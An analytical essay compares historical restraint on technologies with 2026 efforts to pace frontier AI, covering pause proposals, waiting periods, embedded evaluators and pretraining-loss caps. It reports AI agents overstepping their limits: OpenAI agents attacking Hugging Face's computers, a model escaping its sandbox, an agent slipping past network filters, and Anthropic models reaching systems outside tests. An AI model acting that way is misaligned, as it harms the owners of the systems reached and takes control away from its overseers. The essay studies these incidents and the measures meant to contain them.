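AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* compares nuclear power with geoengineering and human challenge trials. Geoengineering would cool the planet by, for example, spraying particles into the upper atmosphere. By the paper's estimate, it could bring benefits of $1–10 trillion a year at a cost of $1–10 billion a year, but nobody has done it. In a human challenge trial, researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. Such trials might have made covid vaccines available more than a month earlier, but nobody ran one until several vaccines had approval.

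Those estimates make the temptation look enormous, but most of the benefit would have gone to the public. A company that cooled the planet could not charge everyone who benefited. AI Impacts considers this the biggest reason to doubt that its cases show strong resistance to temptation, and it seems to me a serious weakness in the evidence. The cases do show that a large social benefit doesn't guarantee funding, but they are much less informative about what happens when a company can keep the profits.

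The cases also show how restraint can last without everyone's agreement. Regulators and ethics committees are blamed if research they approve goes wrong, but get little credit if it goes well and little blame for refusing it, so they have good reason to refuse whatever the benefits. A taboo among climate scientists also helped hold back geoengineering research, but the editor of a major climate journal broke it in 2006, and the number of papers on the subject rose more than twentyfold within two years. AI Impacts doubts that a taboo would work as well for AI, which already has a large body of research and many people whose careers depend on it.

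### Technologies that nobody remembers

Counting the cases on each side is unreliable because nobody has a complete list of the technologies that people could have built. Maas points out that dangerous new weapons are easier to remember than proposals that a committee rejected, which end up in footnotes. Few people have heard of Edward Teller's plans for a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, because nobody built it.

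Historians can greatly underestimate how common restraint is if they know less about the technologies people held back from than about the ones they built. Suppose people built 80 of 100 tempting technologies and held back from the other 20. If historians know about 90% of the first group but only 10% of the second, they will count 72 that were built and two that were not. Restraint will seem to occur less than 3% of the time, when the true figure is 20%.

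Other errors make restraint look more common than it is. People who compile lists of restraint are looking for examples, and may include technologies that did not work well enough. Maas attributes the decline of electric cars in the early twentieth century to a view of petrol cars as more masculine and better suited to touring, but the batteries of the time were also poor. A technology that looks abandoned may only be delayed, as nuclear power in America seems to have been. Secret programmes also make restraint look more complete than it is. Before 1992, a historian could have listed the Soviet Union among the countries that gave up biological weapons, because its programme was secret.

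AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* contains three cases of restraint that the group has investigated and a longer list of plausible ones that it has not. Maas has gathered about 160 candidates and says that many need much further analysis. This evidence is enough to refute the claim that people always build what is possible and valuable, at least on any timescale that matters to a forecast, but not to estimate how often they hold back. Even a reliable average would be of limited use, because AI is unlike most of the technologies on these lists.

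### How AI compares

The table gives rough judgements of how frontier AI compares with the five main cases. The last column covers whether one violator could defeat the purpose of everyone else's restraint.

| Technology | Expected profit | Military value | Cost of entry | Visibility of the work | Could one violator defeat the purpose? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human cloning | Small | Very little | Low | Low until a birth | No |
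| Heritable gene editing | Small now, perhaps large later | Very little | Low | Low until a birth | No |
| Supersonic airliners | Poor | Little | Very high | High | No |
| Nuclear power | Moderate and slow | Some, through its link to weapons | Very high | High | No |
| Biological weapons | None | Disputed | Moderate | Low | Yes, if they used the weapons |
| Frontier AI | Very large and fast | High | Very high, but falling for followers | High for data centres, low for ideas | Possibly |

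Profit is the clearest difference. AI Impacts estimates that the United States could save about $16 billion a year, or about 4% of what Americans spend on electricity, if cheaper nuclear power replaced coal for a fifth of the country's electricity. Anthropic alone took in more than $16 billion in the third quarter of 2026. A nuclear plant also takes years to build and decades to pay for itself, whereas an AI company can sell each model while it works on the next. Maas found that restraint came more easily when a technology would take a long and uncertain time to complete and offered nothing to sell along the way, when one institution controlled it, or when the public disliked it. He thinks these features are absent or weaker in AI.

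Grace argues that if developers came to believe a certain kind of AI would probably kill them, they would have no more reason to build it than to eat sand. People don't need a treaty to stop them from eating sand, because almost everyone can see that it would do them no good. This is a good answer to the claim that economic forces make AI inevitable whatever its effects. But this kind of restraint requires the people with the money and the chips to agree about the danger before they experience it, and at present they do not.

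Because AI developers depend on sales, restricting those sales could also slow AI development. Restrictions on nuclear plants slowed the technology's development because companies learned by building plants. AI developers learn partly from the use of their models, and a government that stopped them from selling new models would also reduce the money for later ones. A sales ban would have less effect on a developer funded by a rich owner or a military, and AI Impacts is very uncertain how much limits on deployment would hold back dangerous systems.

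The comparison is least reassuring on single violations, which could matter more in AI than in other technologies. If one country builds a nuclear reactor over other countries' objections, it adds roughly the risk of one reactor. He Jiankui's gene-editing experiment affected three children, and the norm against heritable gene editing survived. An intelligence explosion might need only one developer to succeed, so restraint that would be considered very successful in nuclear safety could still fail to prevent one.

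The best precedent depends on how much compute the violator would need. If an intelligence explosion requires a large and growing supply of chips, AI resembles nuclear power. Outsiders would have a good chance of noticing the violator's sites, although AI Impacts warns that a data centre training a powerful model may be hard to tell apart from one updating a search engine. If better algorithms can produce an explosion with a modest number of chips, AI is closer to gene editing, where a small team worked in secret and the world learned of it only after the gene-edited children were born.

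## Attempts to slow AI research deliberately

Most of the pressure to restrain nuclear power, cloning and gene editing came from voters, regulators and scientists. In 2026, the people asking for restraint in AI included the chief executives of the companies doing the research. The executives' attempts to slow down are a fairly direct test of whether pursuing the research is a choice, because they are the people who would have to make it.

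### Calls for a pause before August 2026

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking every laboratory to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. No leading developer stopped. A shorter statement in October 2025 called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely. No ban followed, and the four technology companies that spend most on data centres planned to raise their capital spending by up to 80% from 2025 to 2026.

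In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that a pause "made little sense" in 2023 because nobody could have used the time well. Models were then too weak to deceive people or act coherently on their own, and he compares studying their risks to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks an extra year or two would be far more useful now.

In June 2026, Anthropic proposed a "global coordination mechanism" that could slow or even pause AI development, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. The mechanism would be loosely modelled on treaties about intermediate-range nuclear missiles. All the leading laboratories would have to take part, and each would need a credible way to show that it had slowed down. Anthropic gave few other details.

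In July, employees of several companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the American government to back international work on the technical methods and forms of governance that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI research. They did not ask for a pause. The statement's page lists 1,171 signatories, including Amodei and Kaplan of Anthropic, the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta AI and Thinking Machines, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer.

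The request assumes that nobody yet knows how to slow the whole field, even if everyone agrees to. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, added that he would like laboratories to start designing mechanisms for a slowdown before the government gets involved. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally", though OpenAI stopped some of its training within weeks.

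### Partial halts at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI halted training twice in about three months. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) dates the first halt to July, after a group of OpenAI's agents attacked the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 18 August, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, a closed environment for testing. *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model as It Detects Dark Signs* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that the slowdown also covered new model releases. The slowdown cannot have lasted long, because OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra by 11 September and was training agents again by 20 September.

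On that day, an agent being trained for search tasks found a gap in OpenAI's network filters and reached an outside chatbot. *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), in the Beijing newspaper 北京商报, reports that OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes. On 25 September the company stopped training its newest models, evaluating them, and running them with access to tools. It permanently abandoned the affected training run. ChatGPT and the service for business customers continued as normal.

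OpenAI said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". On 30 November its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, wrote about the halt as something in the past, so it apparently lasted nine weeks at most. They said the halt had put OpenAI at a real competitive disadvantage, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Anthropic之后，OpenAI也呼吁给AI发展“踩刹车”* (2026).

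Anthropic took narrower measures after reviewing more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs and finding three cases in which its models had reached systems outside the test. 北京商报 reports that the company moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability work, froze the settings of some reinforcement learning environments, and paused non-essential training.

These halts are good evidence that a frontier developer can stop its most advanced training on its own, even while rivals continue, but weaker evidence that it can stop for long. Both companies kept serving customers, so the income that pays for research continued. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) also reports that OpenAI was so short of computing capacity in September that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. If OpenAI could use the idle training chips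 to serve customers, it may have lost less from the halt than a company with chips to spare would have.

### Amodei's plan and the responses

Amodei published his first essay on 12 September. He had changed his mind about the speed of AI research for two reasons. AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, and the Hugging Face attack had shown what a badly aligned group of agents might do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

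Amodei's plan has three steps. Each frontier company would admit outside evaluators, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step. He stressed that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

Altman had already told his staff that he was considering a voluntary pause coordinated with rivals. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Altman, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft all expressed support within hours of the essay. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most AI chips, disagreed, and Washington dismissed the idea as a hoax. Later that month President Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", although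 he had just agreed with China's president, Xi Jinping, to share information on AI dangers.

The American government accepted some measures. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a post by Altman saying that, under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the laboratories agreed to establish standards and best practices for safety. Amodei adds that the accord advocates steps similar to his outside evaluators. Standards and evaluators can make research safer, but they slow it only if researchers have to wait for them.

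*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) set out five principles for legislation. Companies would have to assess a model's risks before training it or using it internally, and the government or licensed testers would examine it. Evaluators would work inside each company. The law would also limit how fast AI could improve AI, and would block models that reached certain levels of capability without matching gains in safety. A few hours later, Altman and Brockman published an essay proposing a moving cap on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, which developers would raise as confidence in safety methods grew. They named no means of enforcement and no role for government.

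### A waiting period for self-improvement

Amodei's speed limit targets what he calls full recursive self-improvement, in which each model builds its successor without human involvement or understanding. AI already does many smaller jobs in research, such as writing code to filter training data, so a law would have to specify which uses it restricts. He suggests a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a developer could not use a significantly more capable new model to improve the capabilities of future ones. A government agency could extend the period.

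Requiring a developer to wait before using each new model would not stop its research, because it could continue with its older models. If research did stop, and each model took 90 days to build with the help of the one before, a 60-day wait would lengthen each round to 150 days. If AI later shortened the building time to 30 days, the same wait would triple the round to 90 days. A fixed wait would therefore have proportionally more effect as research sped up, which is when a limit is most needed.

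Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates the delay with the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress. He reports median results and stresses that the effects of the longer waits are very uncertain.

| Waiting period | Delay before AI fully automates AI research | Delay before AI automates nearly all office work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
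| 60–90 days | about 2 months | about 3.5–5 months |

The results for waits of 60 to 90 days assume, generously, that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. Amodei's version covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a developer might release many small upgrades and argue that none counts. The developer could also sell the new model to customers during the wait.

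Anthropic has promised to try a 14-day wait. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Häggström (2026) considers this hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that there might be six more generations of Claude between the start of self-improvement and extremely powerful AI, so waiting 14 days for each would total 12 weeks. Lifland's estimates of the delay are lower still, presumably because his model lets research with the older systems continue.

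Anthropic would still use the new model for safety and security research during the 14 days. This is sensible, since the extra time is for safety research, but the boundary between safety and capabilities research is hard to enforce. For example, a better way of finding flaws in training environments makes a model both safer and more capable.

### Embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator is an outsider who works inside a company with roughly an employee's access. Amodei cites the precedent of banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. The evaluators would report incidents, check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, and examine the training process as well as the finished models.

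In the voluntary version, evaluators have no power to stop anything, so a developer could host them and still train at full speed. But other limits depend on them. Without evaluators, nobody outside Anthropic could tell whether its researchers had used a new model on day three of a 14-day wait. Amodei's November proposal would also let the government block both releases and internal training, so it could act on the evaluators' findings. Lifland supports this power but expects constant disputes about which models are too dangerous, because nobody knows much about measuring the risk.

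### Caps on pretraining loss

In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limits based on how well a model predicts text after pretraining. If the model assigns probability p to each piece of text (a token) that actually comes next, its loss over N tokens is

loss = −(1/N) · Σ log p

A lower loss means better prediction. With natural logarithms, a model that always gave the correct token a probability of 40% would have a loss of about 0.92, and at 50% the loss would be about 0.69. Perplexity, the other common measure, is e raised to the power of the loss, so the two rise and fall together.

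Pachocki expects new "transformative capabilities" once loss reaches roughly 0.68 to 0.70, though he does not know what they will be. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes his proposal that developers commit to not crossing a common limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a concrete milestone, and then agree on the next limit. One possible milestone is a successor to today's practice of monitoring a model's written reasoning.

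Unlike counting chips, the proposal accounts for better algorithms, which can lower loss without additional compute. It also applies regardless of how much of the research AI does. But Davidmanheim points out that losses from different companies are not directly comparable, because Anthropic divides text into more tokens than OpenAI does. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 90. A model that divides the passage into 100 tokens has an average loss of 0.90 per token, while one that divides it into 130 has an average of 0.69 and seems to have reached Pachocki's threshold. Measuring loss per character would fix this, and OpenAI employees replied that the adjustment is easy.

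Kaplan answered Pachocki on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's loss curve and three objections to using loss as a limit. His first objection is that loss does not measure anything a model learns through reinforcement learning. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports the figures Kaplan used, which combine OpenAI's losses with Anthropic's index of capability.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
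|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A cap at 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet rose from 130 to 140 with almost no change in loss. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) had warned almost two years earlier that planned laws relied too heavily on the assumption that capability comes from larger pretraining.

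Kaplan's second objection is that developers could easily cheat by changing the training so that a model's loss looks worse while its abilities stay the same. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give an extreme example in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. A model that never produces the letter Z assigns it a probability of zero, so its loss is infinite on any text that contains a Z, yet it could still be extremely capable. Auditors would notice that trick, but they might struggle to tell whether an unusual choice of training data was cheating or ordinary research.

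Kaplan's third objection is that a cap would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of misaligned behaviour. Anthropic uses thousands of environments for this training and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to recent incidents, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026). Besides loss, Kaplan would measure a model's capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

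The first objection is the strongest, and Pachocki had already conceded that loss does not capture advances outside pretraining. Larsen and colleagues think today's pretrained models may already be good enough for reinforcement learning to turn them into superhuman AI researchers. If so, an intelligence explosion could still happen under a cap on loss.

Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that a developer under the cap could also keep looking for better pretraining methods, save them until the cap rose, and then use them all at once. This would produce an algorithm overhang like the chip overhang that can build up during a halt. A rival could also steal the methods in the meantime. Larsen and colleagues still favour a cap, ideally combined with limits on pretraining research, because a delay is useful even if faster progress follows.

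The AI Futures Project prefers a cap on the compute that developers use for AI research. This would restrict experiments, which would slow the discovery of new methods as well as their use. A developer could keep all its chips and customers, but would have to use more of the chips for other work. It could return them to research as soon as the cap ended, and until then it would have an incentive to label research as something else.

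### Objections and replies

Competition with China is the main reason American officials give for refusing to slow down. Trump said that people who wanted brakes wanted to stop American progress "because we're leading China by a lot". But a large lead would also let the United States slow down, at least for a time, without falling behind. Parekh reports that Amodei thinks American laboratories are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead. A six-week delay would use up about an eighth to a quarter of that lead, if Chinese developers kept their present pace without new American work to learn from.

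Amodei wants to protect the American lead over China by tightening export controls on chips. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that the United States can restrain China in other ways and still take reasonable precautions. Lifland thinks this would not allow enough time to make superintelligence safe. He expects that to take many years of slower progress, far longer than any American lead, so he thinks only an agreement with China would be enough. He would pause American research first, to show that the offer of an agreement was serious, and resume it as slowly as possible if China refused.

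Antitrust law is a more immediate obstacle for American companies. It generally forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict output, and a joint promise to delay better products could look like such an agreement. Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. Legislation would solve the problem. Under Pachocki's proposal, as Kaplan describes it, each developer would adopt the limits individually. That might reduce the legal risk, but no developer could then hold another to its promise.

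Investors reacted less badly than the objection about competition would suggest. Anthropic had sold its shares to the public at $83, and the price fell below that in late November. On the day Amodei announced the waiting period and a delay to the next model, the price rose about 8%, to $98.85 in early trading. This is weak evidence, because it covers only one morning and investors may have judged the measures too small to reduce profits. They might react very differently to a halt that cost Anthropic a year of sales.

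Some critics doubt that the companies are sincere. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that he did not think Anthropic's June proposal was "a genuine call to slow down", and that Amodei wanted to continue at full speed. A company can gain a reputation for caution by asking for limits that it expects never to face, and it can benefit if the limits hold back its rivals. But Amodei's proposed law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, leaving smaller competitors free to catch up, and OpenAI gave away useful information by publishing its losses. These are real disadvantages, but small ones for companies that say the danger is catastrophic.

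Verification is hardest between countries. The missile treaties Anthropic mentioned in June covered objects that inspectors could count. Inspectors could also see data centres, but to verify a limit on algorithms or on a company's internal use of a model, they would need access to the company's records and staff. Embedded evaluators could have that access in the United States, but it is difficult to imagine China admitting American evaluators on the same terms, or the United States admitting Chinese ones. Outsiders cannot check even the evidence for Pachocki's proposal, because it comes from OpenAI's private code.

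Amodei says that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable". He thinks authoritarian states would then build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that people can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. So he does not regard his own company's research as inevitable, and he must mean that stopping everyone is infeasible. Häggström does not think slowing down is a sufficient substitute for stopping. He compares it to driving more slowly in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver ought to stop the car.

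### What had slowed by early December 2026

The clearest reductions were in particular training runs. OpenAI lost up to nine weeks of work on its most advanced models after 25 September, in addition to the time lost in the summer, and scrapped one run. Anthropic postponed pretraining of its next model from November until at least January. No incident forced the delay, and Anthropic used the time to protect its models from theft and improve alignment.

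Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better safeguards against misuse. Parekh reports that dozens of technical staff had moved from the main capability teams to alignment, security and safeguards, and that more than 100 others were moving, including several senior leaders. Taking experienced researchers off capability work probably slows it more than postponing one run, though nobody has measured the effect. In Lifland's model, the six-week postponement delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because research on better methods continues. He thinks that estimate is slightly too low.

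The available data on progress show no slowdown. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that the loss of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February. At the recent rate, loss would fall from 0.70 to 0.68, the whole of Pachocki's window, in seven weeks, compared with eleven months at the earlier rate. The test data are limited, and Ord suspects that the sharp bend in the curve comes from how OpenAI measured the loss. Most of the models also predate the autumn's measures, so any effect of those measures would not yet be visible.

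The 14-day wait was still a promise in early December. It begins only when training ends, so it may not affect the model that Anthropic has postponed until well into 2027. A law or an agency would have to impose the 60-to-90-day wait. Developers had not agreed on a cap on loss, what milestone would lift it, or who would judge whether they had kept to it.
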